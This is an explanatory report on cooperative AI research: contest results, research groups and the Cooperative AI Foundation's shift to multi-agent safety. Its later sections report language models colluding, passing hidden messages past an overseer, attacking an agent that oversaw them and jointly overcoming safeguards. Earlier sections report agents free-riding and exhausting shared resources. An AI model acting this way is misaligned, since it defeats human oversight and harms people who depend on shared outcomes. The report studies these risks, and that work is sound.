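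#### Ranking the agents

The main ranking used Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into one number per player. After the first round, MegaMind led with a rating of 1588, and the rational agent had 1477. On the usual scale, that gap corresponds to MegaMind doing better in about 65% of comparisons.

Elo represents strength as a single number. If A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of ratings can describe them properly. Smith and colleagues therefore also used voting methods, which combine many rankings of the agents as an election combines ballots. The choice of method considerably changed the order below the very top. Taehun Cha's agent, the eventual winner, came fourth on Elo, joint second by one voting method and eighth by another.

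The top five entries and the rational agent then played one another. Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with an agent designed to find common ground with others while still taking its own expected profit into account. MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, had done best with the organisers' characters. In this round it came last by Elo rating, below the baseline, although it ranked fourth under the voting methods.

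#### Negotiation, persuasion and norms

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Scores varied greatly between scenarios, and in one the average approached 0.9. Smith and colleagues report that the agents were moderately successful at negotiating but had much more difficulty persuading others and enforcing norms, such as getting someone to stop behaving selfishly.

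They based this partly on labels they had given each world before the contest, stating which skills it should require. The labels for persuasion, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a fall of 10 to 20 percentage points in an average agent's expected score. The negotiation label was associated with a fall in the same range, so negotiation was a relative strength at best.

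With only five worlds, it is hard to tell the effect of a skill from the effect of a particular world. The persuasion label applies to every world except Haggling, so an agent that seems weak at persuasion could instead be weak at almost anything else that Haggling does not require. The coordination label applies only to Pub Coordination. A more convincing test would vary how much persuasion an agent needs within a single world.

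A separate analysis provides some further evidence that persuasion matters. It found that persuasion was the main skill distinguishing the best agents from the baseline, but it relied on the same labels.

Several participants reported that their agents had done much better in the development phase than in the hidden test, which suggests that they had fitted the agents too closely to the practice scenarios. The small model also caused problems, as it sometimes produced meaningless output and agents said one thing and did another. Of the 20 teams that answered a survey, 14 felt held back by a lack of computing power. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2024) had offered $50,000 in computing credits, but contestants received $33,000.

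### Prizes that reward spite

One Concordia team described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment" and built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning. The contest was about cooperation, but prizes for rank give contestants a reason to think this way, as Caspar Oesterheld explains in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026).

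If two retaliators play ten rounds of the server game and cooperate throughout, they tie at 30 points each. If one of them instead defects in the first round, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and both then get 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. The defector wins 14 to 9, with less than half the points it would have earned by cooperating. When there are only two entrants, rank depends entirely on the difference between their scores, so a prize for rank turns the game into one of pure conflict.

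More entrants make this kind of spite less attractive. If a player defects in the same way in a field of 40, it loses 16 points and its partner loses 21. The defector therefore gains 5 points relative to its partner but loses 16 relative to each of the other 38 entrants. For this reason, Oesterheld guesses that spite has not mattered much in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments.

He is more worried about complex games, where players may find ways to hurt each other while losing little themselves. In his example, a player sometimes gets a chance to secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without losing any of their own. A player who cares only about points has no reason to do this, but one who cares about rank does, and would even give up a few points for the chance. If A has 290 points, B has 300, and A gives up 1 point to make B lose 100, A wins by 289 to 200, although together they have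 lost 101 points.

#### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to pay contestants in proportion to their points. But this would pay people just for entering, and charging an entry fee to prevent that could bring the contest under gambling law. The organisers also cannot control prestige, which would still go to whoever came first.

Paying by points would not remove every bad incentive either. In GLEE's persuasion game, a seller advises a buyer about goods whose quality only the seller knows, and misleading advice can earn the seller more points. Galat and Rizoiu randomly varied how often their agents recommended bad goods. When the goods were worth their price on average, sellers that recommended everything made a sale 81% of the time, compared with 61% for honest sellers. When the goods were worth less than their price on average, recommending everything reduced sales by about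 7 percentage points.

Oesterheld's preferred solution is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Each agent plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own group. An agent therefore cannot improve its rank by lowering an opponent's score.

The drawback is less information about each agent. With 40 entrants, each would face the 20 in the other group instead of all 39 opponents (Oesterheld says 19, but each group has 20 members). If the opponents are a random sample, the sampling error in an agent's average score is about 40% larger.

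Outsiders could also undo the split. If the organisers publish the agents, anyone can run a full tournament and announce a single winner, and if they publish the scores, anyone can merge the two lists. Publishing only the rankings would make this harder, but readers could not tell a close second from a distant one. Entrants would also have more reason to choose risky strategies, since narrowly missing first place would earn them less credit.

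The split would have helped little at NeurIPS. Melting Pot teams played against the organisers' background agents, not each other's agents, so their agents did not attack outsiders to lower a rival's rank. Concordia's final put rivals in the same games, but splitting five finalists would leave groups of two and three. With so few finalists, the organisers could rank the agents on their play with hidden background characters and run the games between finalists as an unranked exhibition. The finalists would then have less reason to hurt one another, but also less reason to try hard.

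### General cooperation or particular games

The contest results are now old. The Melting Pot entries date from 2023, and Gemma 2 was small even when it came out in 2024, so an average of 0.426 in Concordia is poor evidence of how well a language-model agent would cooperate in late 2026. The software is still in use. Version 2.0 of Concordia came out in August 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog, and the United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) describes a free tool for building Concordia simulations without writing code.

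Much newer models still have trouble with Clean Up. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on a version in which agents must first discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. Five copies of the same model played together over five trials with the same map and rules, and each copy kept notes between trials.

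Most teams earned more in the second trial than in the first as they learned the rules, but their agents also learned to free-ride. Guo and colleagues measured this with the "effective number of cleaners", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each agent's share of the cleaning. If five agents share the work equally, the number is 5. If one does 60% and the other four do 10% each, it is 1/(0.36 + 0.04), or 2.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model. Unlike the score in the 2023 contest, this measure shows how evenly a team shares the work.

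Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while two of the others almost stopped cleaning. The team did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

In a second world, where apples grow back only if players leave some on the trees, every team eventually destroyed the orchard. Claude held out longest when playing with copies of itself, but stopped restraining itself in mixed teams. "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile," it wrote in one note. "Eat fast." Both results come from only three randomly generated set-ups per world, and the agents could not talk to one another, so they could not make promises or complain.

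Free-riding in Clean Up appeared with hand-written rules in 2023 and with leading language models in 2026, which suggests that it comes mainly from the game's incentives and will not disappear just because models improve. Skilled designers in both contests looked for ways to gain at their partners' expense, which also has implications for measuring cooperation.

The rankings are much less likely to generalise. The Melting Pot winner did badly in one of its four worlds, and MegaMind fell from first to last when its partners changed. Small changes in set-up can matter as much as the choice of model. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma reported in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round, but 25% when shown 80. Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated. By contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026)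 reports that recent models consistently defected in the single-round dilemmas of a newer benchmark, CoopEval.

In both contests, the hidden tests had unfamiliar partners, and Concordia's also had new settings, but teams had practised the underlying games. The contests were a reasonable test of whether an agent can cooperate with strangers in a familiar situation. To show general cooperative intelligence, an agent would also have to recognise an opportunity to cooperate in a game that its designers had never seen.

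### Newcomers

The contests were a fairly cheap way to involve people. The 2023 grant of $134,175 works out at about $5,800 for each of the 23 teams that reached the final evaluation, less than a third of the cost of one fellow in Cape Town, though this figure excludes Google DeepMind's contribution. The grant also paid for new tests that other researchers can use.

Some participants stayed in the field. Akash Kundu, who took part in the Concordia contest, later became a Cape Town fellow, and Manuela Chacon-Chamorro went on to the 2025 summer school. Yali Du of King's College London, another participant, helped develop OpenSocialJax. Peter Stone, who took part in 2024, was already involved in the field and had given a keynote at the first cooperative AI workshop in 2020. The foundation has not published how many of the 197 participants had worked on cooperation before, or how many still do.

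## University and company groups that took up the agenda

The contests attracted individuals, but a field lasts longer when research groups take it up, because groups train students and can carry on after a grant ends. A group belongs to cooperative AI if it has a continuing programme, rather than just one paper or workshop visit, on how AI agents with different interests can cooperate or on AI that helps people cooperate.

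The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) helped to start some of the groups that meet this test and supported others that already existed. The rest are independent, meaning that they work on the same questions without a known grant from CAIF. These categories are based on funding, so an independent group may still have gained students or ideas from CAIF's events.

| Group | Grade | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|
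| FOCAL, Carnegie Mellon | Started with the foundation's help | Paper in October 2026 |
| FLAIR, Oxford | Started with the foundation's help | Recruiting in spring 2026 for posts lasting until 2028 |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner's laboratory, Washington | Supported | Mentoring in Cape Town in early 2026 |
| Zhijing Jin's laboratory, Toronto | Supported | Paper in November 2026 |
| Michael Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty, Michigan | Supported | Grant running into 2026 |
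| Center on Long-Term Risk | Supported | Grant running into 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Independent | Teaching at the August 2026 summer school |
| Cooperative AI Lab, King's College London | Independent | Keynote talk in November 2026 |
| Tan Zhi-Xuan, National University of Singapore | Independent | Teaching at the August 2026 summer school |

### FOCAL and agents that can read each other's code

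When Vincent Conitzer left Duke University for Carnegie Mellon, two gifts paid for a new laboratory there, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, $500,000 came from the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the foundation's own donor. The center could probably have started the laboratory without the foundation's money. By 2023 FOCAL had a third backer, a fund advised by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) acknowledges all three.

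FOCAL aims to develop a game theory for AI agents, which differ from people in that their owners can copy them and let others read their code. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets out the agenda, starting with a game called the traveller's dilemma. Two agents each provide half of a service at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent receives a payoff equal to the quality of the service. The agent that chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they chose the same quality.

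If both choose 7, each gets 9. But either agent can get 10 by dropping to 6, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and this continues until both reach 0. That is the only equilibrium, and each gets 2 there. Adding more quality levels makes the bonus tiny compared with what is at stake, but the result is the same. Unlike in the server example, where each agent served a different firm, both agents' goals here almost exactly match the public's, yet they still ruin the service.

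Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that repeating such games is a good enough remedy, because some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. In a model of players on a social network, a small change in conditions could also switch everyone from cooperating to defecting.

Copying offers another possible route to cooperation. Suppose agent A in the server example knows that B is running the same software. B will make the same decision as A, so A seems to be choosing between a payoff of 3 for both and 1 for both, and should cooperate. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Evidential decision theorists accept it because A's cooperation is good evidence that B will cooperate, while causal decision theorists reject it because A's choice does not cause B's. Neither side offers much help to an engineer trying to build a learning agent that cooperates with its copy.

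Cooperation is more secure when programs can read each other's code. Suppose each firm submits a program that can read the other firm's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both firms submit this program, each gets 3. If A's firm switches to any other program, B defects and A gets at most 1. Neither firm gains by switching, so the two can cooperate even if they meet only once. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

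A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because an extra space in the code would make two such programs defect. Caspar Oesterheld designed a sturdier program, which cooperates 1% of the time without checking anything. The other 99% of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of Oesterheld's programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one happens to cooperate, after about 100 steps on average, and every program in the chain then copies that move. Both therefore always cooperate, even if their programmers wrote the code differently. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 99% of the time, so the defector's average payoff is only 1.04. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies this family of programs.

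Kovařík and colleagues prove that the ability to simulate an opponent can help both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one does not trust the other. But in some other games, it leaves both worse off.

Most companies will not publish their agents' code, but an agent might still learn how similar another agent is to itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which Conitzer and Oesterheld wrote with Jakob Foerster of Oxford and others, shows that this knowledge can be enough for a cooperative equilibrium. In the paper's experiments, though, agents that simply learned the best response to each other did not find it.

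In a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, describes a test of the idea on language models. Akash Kundu, who had worked on the same idea in Cape Town, co-led the study. The models generally cooperated more when the researchers reported a higher similarity score. But scores based on random numbers had nearly the same effect as scores from a meaningful comparison, so anyone who controlled the score could make an agent cooperate with an unfamiliar agent.

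Other groups have also studied programs that can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which Kleiman-Weiner co-wrote, studies language models that write their own programs and adapt them after reading their opponents' code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues find that agents cooperate more when they know more about each other, which is dangerous if they are colluding against human overseers.

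### CoopEval

In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), FOCAL and Jin's laboratory in Toronto compared four mechanisms for resolving social dilemmas, testing each on the same language models. The mechanisms change the agents' situation but not their goals.

Two of the mechanisms rely on agents expecting future rounds. In repetition, the same agents keep meeting and can see each other's last three moves. In reputation, agents get a new partner every round and can see what that partner did before. A fuller version of reputation also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done. In both, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which in theory is more than enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

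The other two rely on binding arrangements. In mediation, agents can delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. In the server example, a good mediator would cooperate for both agents if both delegated, and defect for an agent that delegated alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating.

In contracting, agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose a lone defector in the server example must pay the other agent 3. A then gets 3 by cooperating, whatever B does. Defecting would bring A only 2 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, so A does better by cooperating. In the experiment, the agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

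Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation between rational agents. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not show what agents will do.

The main tests used the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models were instructed to maximise their own points. In most of the experiment, every combination of models played three times, and the study produced more than 50,000 decisions.

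In the table, agents score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after simulated natural selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
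| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracting | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated, and selection soon removed it. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selection instead favoured models that cooperated with one another. The models usually justified their decisions at least partly by self-interest, which suggests that they understood why cooperation was in their interest.

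Reputation worked poorly, for reasons that are still unclear. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. More information about the past also made results worse, as it had for GPT-OSS-20B in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A mechanism could achieve a high average score even if it let some models exploit others, because the exploiters' payoffs count fully towards the average. Under contracting, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

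The exact ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because the margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap and the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. The experiment also enforced contracts automatically. Between real firms, somebody would have to check what the agents did and collect the payments, and the score doesn't account for that work. The results are still useful to a designer choosing a mechanism for a marketplace, because they show that current models handle explicit payments much better than they handle other agents' histories.

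The selection result warrants more caution because the simulation included only six general-purpose models, none built to exploit the others. Tewolde says the group is now studying whether cooperation survives against more strategic opponents and whether the same mechanisms make collusion easier.

### FLAIR and opponent shaping

A £166,370 grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation to the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) at Oxford paid for the group's first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. The foundation says the grant helped the laboratory grow faster. Foerster was already setting up the laboratory, so FLAIR only just counts as a group that the foundation helped to start.

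FLAIR is best known in cooperative AI for opponent shaping. An ordinary learning agent looks for the best response to what other agents are doing now, while a shaping agent also considers how its behaviour will change what they learn to do later.

Suppose A and B play the server game many times, and B gradually shifts towards whichever move has earned it more. If A always cooperates, B learns to defect, because defecting earns it 5 a round. If A instead copies B's previous move, B earns 3 a round by steadily cooperating and 1 by steadily defecting, so it learns to cooperate and both get 3.

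A can also use B's learning to exploit B. Suppose A always defects after B defects, but cooperates only 60% of the time after B cooperates. B now averages 1.8 a round by always cooperating, which is more than the 1 it would get by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate. A averages 3.8. Opponent shaping is dual-use because the same method that taught B to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal.

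Foerster and others published an early version of the method in 2018, before the foundation existed. Work continued after the grant ended. Jakob N. Foerster's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists two papers on opponent shaping in 2024. Akbir Khan led one, on more complex games. The other is about how much experience the method needs. This matters in practice because a shaping agent may have to watch its opponent learn many times before finding a good strategy, and few real opponents would keep playing that long.

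*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the method to language models. A shaping agent plays a series of games against an opponent that updates its behaviour as they play. The shaping agent has to infer those updates from a running summary, in ordinary language, of both sides' moves.

Foerster has since found much larger funders. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page on Jakob Foerster lists a European Research Council grant in 2023 and later awards from Amazon and JPMorgan. In spring 2026 the Foerster Lab for AI Research advertised two postdoctoral posts on AI agents that can support and collaborate with people. The advertisement's emphasis on collaborative tasks suggests that these posts focus less on conflicting interests than the work on opponent shaping does.

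Schroeder de Witt now runs his own group, the Oxford Witt Lab, which is the field's second at Oxford. It studies the security of interacting agents, including secret collusion and attacks that are hard or impossible to detect. According to the University of Oxford's *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, he has raised more than £3.5 million as sole lead researcher, over twenty times the foundation's grant. He might well have had a similar career without the grant, but the foundation paid his salary early on.

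### GovSim and the shared lake

The foundation supports Kleiman-Weiner's Computational Minds and Machines Lab at the University of Washington with a grant to study how norms emerge among self-interested agents. The grant summary gives GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, as an example of the test environments the project would develop. The grant began in 2024, and Kleiman-Weiner, Jin and others had released GovSim by April of that year, so the foundation probably helped to extend existing work.

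*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of a resource-sharing simulation, about fishing, grazing and pollution, that all use the same arithmetic. In the fishing version, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

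The agents can safely catch 10 tons each a month, because the 50 tons left will double back to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls to 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents empty the lake. They catch 160 tons in total, compared with 600 over a full year at 10 tons each.

GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models tested in 2024, keeping the resource going for all twelve months in eight of its fifteen runs (53%). Claude 3 Opus managed this in 47% of runs and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Many models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, never did, and usually destroyed the resource in the first month.

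Agents that could communicate overused the resource 21% less than agents that could not, and most of what they said was negotiation. Cooperation was fairly easy to disrupt. When the researchers added a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor forecasting. Agents lasted longer when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a later study of groups with unequal power, gives the same explanation. It is therefore unclear how much the original results reflect cooperation, because an agent that tries to cooperate may still fail if it cannot work out that 12 tons each will empty the lake.

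The 2024 survival rates are a poor guide to today's models, which are much better at this kind of arithmetic. But better forecasting may not be enough. In the orchard experiment by Guo and colleagues, Claude stopped holding back because it expected others to eat the apples first, and a more accurate forecast can make that kind of conflict worse. However, those agents could not talk to each other, and talking was a major reason GovSim's groups kept cooperating.

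*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents in the fishing game propose and vote on rules, which the software then carries out. When the lake had plenty for everyone, this self-government raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of groups in which all five agents survived. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies failures to cooperate that don't come from conflicting interests. The agents are instructed to help each other and lose nothing by helping, but they still fail to work together. Mechanisms like those in CoopEval might not fix this, since the incentives are already right.

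Researchers outside the team that built GovSim have also used it. One group published a reproducibility study in 2025, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the game to test how relationships between agents affect groups running on models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B. Researchers who use the same test can build on one another's results without applying to the foundation or attending its events.

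### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind was working on cooperation before the foundation existed. Joel Leibo and colleagues published a study of social dilemmas with multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2017. Its researchers later produced Melting Pot, Concordia and a 2022 paper on negotiation and honesty in Diplomacy.

The company counts as independent because its programme did not depend on the Cooperative AI Foundation's money. It influenced the foundation more than the foundation influenced it, since its researchers helped to create the foundation and two of them, Dafoe and Graepel, are trustees. In autumn 2025 the foundation also listed three advisers with posts at the company: Leibo, Edward Hughes and Natasha Jaques, who is also a professor at the University of Washington.

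Its researchers also teach in the foundation's programmes. Raphael Köster gave an online seminar in 2025 on using neural networks to model people, so that designers can predict how people will respond to new rules. At the 2026 summer school, Marc Lanctot argued that research should move beyond perfectly rational adversaries. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, he presented methods that build a population of strategies, so that an agent learns to deal with many kinds of partner. He also argued that a safe agent must keep track of who it is dealing with and how their behaviour changes.

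One company's support gives the field experienced researchers and well-maintained software that a small charity could not pay for, but it also makes the field's main tests depend on that company's priorities. If the company loses interest, other researchers can keep using the published code, but they would have to maintain it themselves.

### Other universities and companies

Jin's laboratory in Toronto combines work on social dilemmas with research on deception and moral reasoning in language models. Tewolde and colleagues thank the foundation, German government programmes and other AI safety funders for supporting the laboratory. Nisarg Shah, also at the University of Toronto, studies how AI can find proposals that appeal to groups of people who disagree, and how language models can write new proposals when no existing one is good enough.

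At the University of Michigan, Wellman and Chakraborty are using their grant from the foundation to develop standard measures of cooperation. They want to measure both how much an agent cares about other people's outcomes and how competent it is at improving them. An agent that cares about others but negotiates badly would score lower than one that finds a deal everybody likes.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is older than the foundation and helped lay the groundwork for FOCAL. Oesterheld worked there from 2016 to 2018, before becoming FOCAL's assistant director, and has since moved to Redwood Research. Emery Cooper began the research for *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* at the center. The foundation has supported the center through a grant for Mia Taylor's work on spite, but the center's interest in conflict between AI systems did not come from the foundation.

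The Cooperative AI Lab at King's College London has grown without a known grant from the foundation. Yali Du leads the group, which worked with Leibo to build SocialJax, a fast set of multi-agent test environments. In 2026 the lab announced four new doctoral students, a postdoctoral researcher and six visitors. Not all of them will study cooperation, since the lab also works on alignment and reasoning in language models.

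In Singapore, Tan Zhi-Xuan works on agents that are cooperative by design, and on institutions that could help large numbers of people and AI systems cooperate. She starts from a future in which many organisations deploy different AI systems for different purposes. Conitzer and Oesterheld start from much the same future, but they study how agents that may be entirely selfish could cooperate.

Some recent work comes from organisations that do not yet have a clear programme in cooperative AI. One is Gradient Institute, an independent research organisation, where Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) for the Australian government. The report covers agents that operate across several organisations, and it shows that the field's questions now interest people who have to manage AI systems in use.

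The documented links between the field and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are mostly individual people. Khan and the former trustee Dario Amodei work at Anthropic. Noam Brown, an adviser to the foundation, works at OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz, another former trustee, is at Microsoft. These ties do not amount to a continuing research programme on cooperation, though the companies may study it internally. Some industry money reaches the field indirectly through the Frontier Model Forum, which the three companies founded with Google and which has supported Jin's group.

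## Multi-agent safety, policy work and joint funding since 2024

Multi-agent safety is the study of harms that arise when AI agents interact, even if each agent is safe on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) was founded to make AI systems better at cooperating, and since 2024 it has put more of its effort into preventing these harms. The two aims often call for the same research because many of the harms occur when agents fail to cooperate, though some result from cooperation itself.

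### When cooperation is the problem

Suppose two petrol stations each let an AI agent set prices, with the same payoffs as in the server example. Keeping the price high counts as cooperating, and undercutting the rival as defecting. If both agents undercut, each station gets 1, and if both keep prices high, each gets 3. The extra money comes from drivers. If drivers lose 6 in total, the stations' combined gain of 4 still leaves a net loss of 2.

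Any method that gets the agents to share the server could also keep petrol prices high. The agents could sign a binding contract, read each other's code or punish undercutting in later rounds. An agent that looks only at its payoff table cannot distinguish the two situations, because the table does not include the drivers.

Counting the drivers' losses would resolve this example, but someone still has to decide whose losses to include. In one simulated world of the 2024 Concordia contest, workers could strike together to win higher pay at their employer's expense, and few people would want AI agents to treat that as collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies how to curb collusion between language models in simulated markets, reports that distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation is still an open problem.

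### From "improve" to "understand and control"

The Cooperative AI Foundation's original mission was to support research that would improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all. In its strategy for 2024, the foundation wrote that it and its grantees sought to "understand and control" cooperation. It said it chose "control" over "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable.

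By spring 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation had changed its mission. In its advertisement for a chief executive, it summed up its 2021 mission as "improve". Its mission was now to make sure people can understand and control how far AI systems cooperate, and it also wanted to expand AI's potential to improve human cooperation.

The new wording has practical consequences because a funder that wants to control cooperation, rather than only improve cooperative intelligence, has more reason to pay for a tool that stops agents from cooperating. Still, the change is more in emphasis than in belief. Dafoe and colleagues had discussed dual-use abilities in 2020, and Jesse Clifton, later a trustee, gave a foundation seminar on differential progress with Sammy Martin in March 2022. The foundation also still uses the old wording, including in its June 2026 announcement of the joint research fund.

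### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The foundation made its fullest case for multi-agent safety in February 2025 with *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), which classifies the ways groups of AI agents can fail. The report leaves out problems that would arise in much the same way with a single agent, including alignment.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The training made a clash very likely, but each model had learned a good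 rule, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

Conflict is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. Mutual defection in the server example therefore counts as conflict, although neither agent has attacked the other. The most worrying cases are military. Hammond and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some way, even though they had peaceful alternatives. Because the consequences were simulated, this is better evidence that AI military advisers need careful testing than that they would start a war.

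This definition of conflict leaves out some serious harms. If A defects while B cooperates, A gets 5 and B gets 0. No other outcome would help B without hurting A, so the exploitation does not count as conflict. A successful threat does not count either, because if B pays A 2 to avoid an attack, A gains what B loses. Hammond and colleagues discuss coercion and extortion under conflict, but their definition, read strictly, covers only threats that agents carry out and resources they waste on making or resisting threats.

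Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The main real-world example comes from Germany, where many petrol stations began using algorithms to adjust prices automatically in 2017. Researchers found that this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. Collusion more easily explains why the increase was largest where stations had only one rival, although better predictions of demand could also raise margins.

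Collusion could also undermine AI safety, because many proposed safety methods use one AI system to check or challenge another. The checking system might help the other hide its mistakes, or the supervised systems might exchange secret messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The much older GPT-2 could not do it.

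Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent can pursue a harmful goal more effectively. If they are right, ordinary commercial progress will solve much of the miscoordination problem, and a charity should concentrate on conflict and collusion.

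#### Seven risk factors

The same circumstances can lead to more than one kind of failure. For example, a buyer and a seller who do not know each other's limits may miss a good deal or end up in a costly dispute. Hammond and colleagues describe seven such risk factors, which overlap and are not meant to be a complete list.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents mislead others, or fail to agree because each knows something the other does not | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
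| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the whole group's behaviour | Falsehoods and bias spread as AI systems pass on information |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour agents that behave badly | Cooperation failed to evolve in groups of language-model agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops | The "flash crash" on financial markets in 2010 |
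| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or cannot take back a threat | Automated military deterrence |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has | Several safe models together overcame safeguards |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents have weaknesses that single agents lack | Agents attacked an agent that was overseeing them, without being told to |

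#### Authors and reception

The 44 authors came from about 30 institutions, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Harvard. They include the foundation's research director, its current chair and seven people who had received its research grants. The classification is therefore the work of people central to the field, not an outside assessment of the field's importance. Authorship did not require agreement with every claim, so the number of authors is only weak evidence of consensus.

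Other researchers soon adopted the classification. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the seven risk factors and treats multi-agent risks as a separate category. *Institutional AI* uses the three failures and the seven factors to introduce its work on collusion. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin also discussed the findings in *Multi-agent risks*, although it called the publisher the "Cooperative AI Institute". These uses suggest that the vocabulary is useful, but none of the three publications tests whether the seven factors are the right ones or how likely the harms are.

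### Policy work

#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined the consultation on the Code, presented a short version of its draft report on multi-agent risks, and took part in the working groups on classifying and reducing risks. The foundation reports that later drafts included most of the material on multi-agent risks that it had added to the classification. It does not list the additions or say how many reached the final Code, and other participants may have wanted the same changes.

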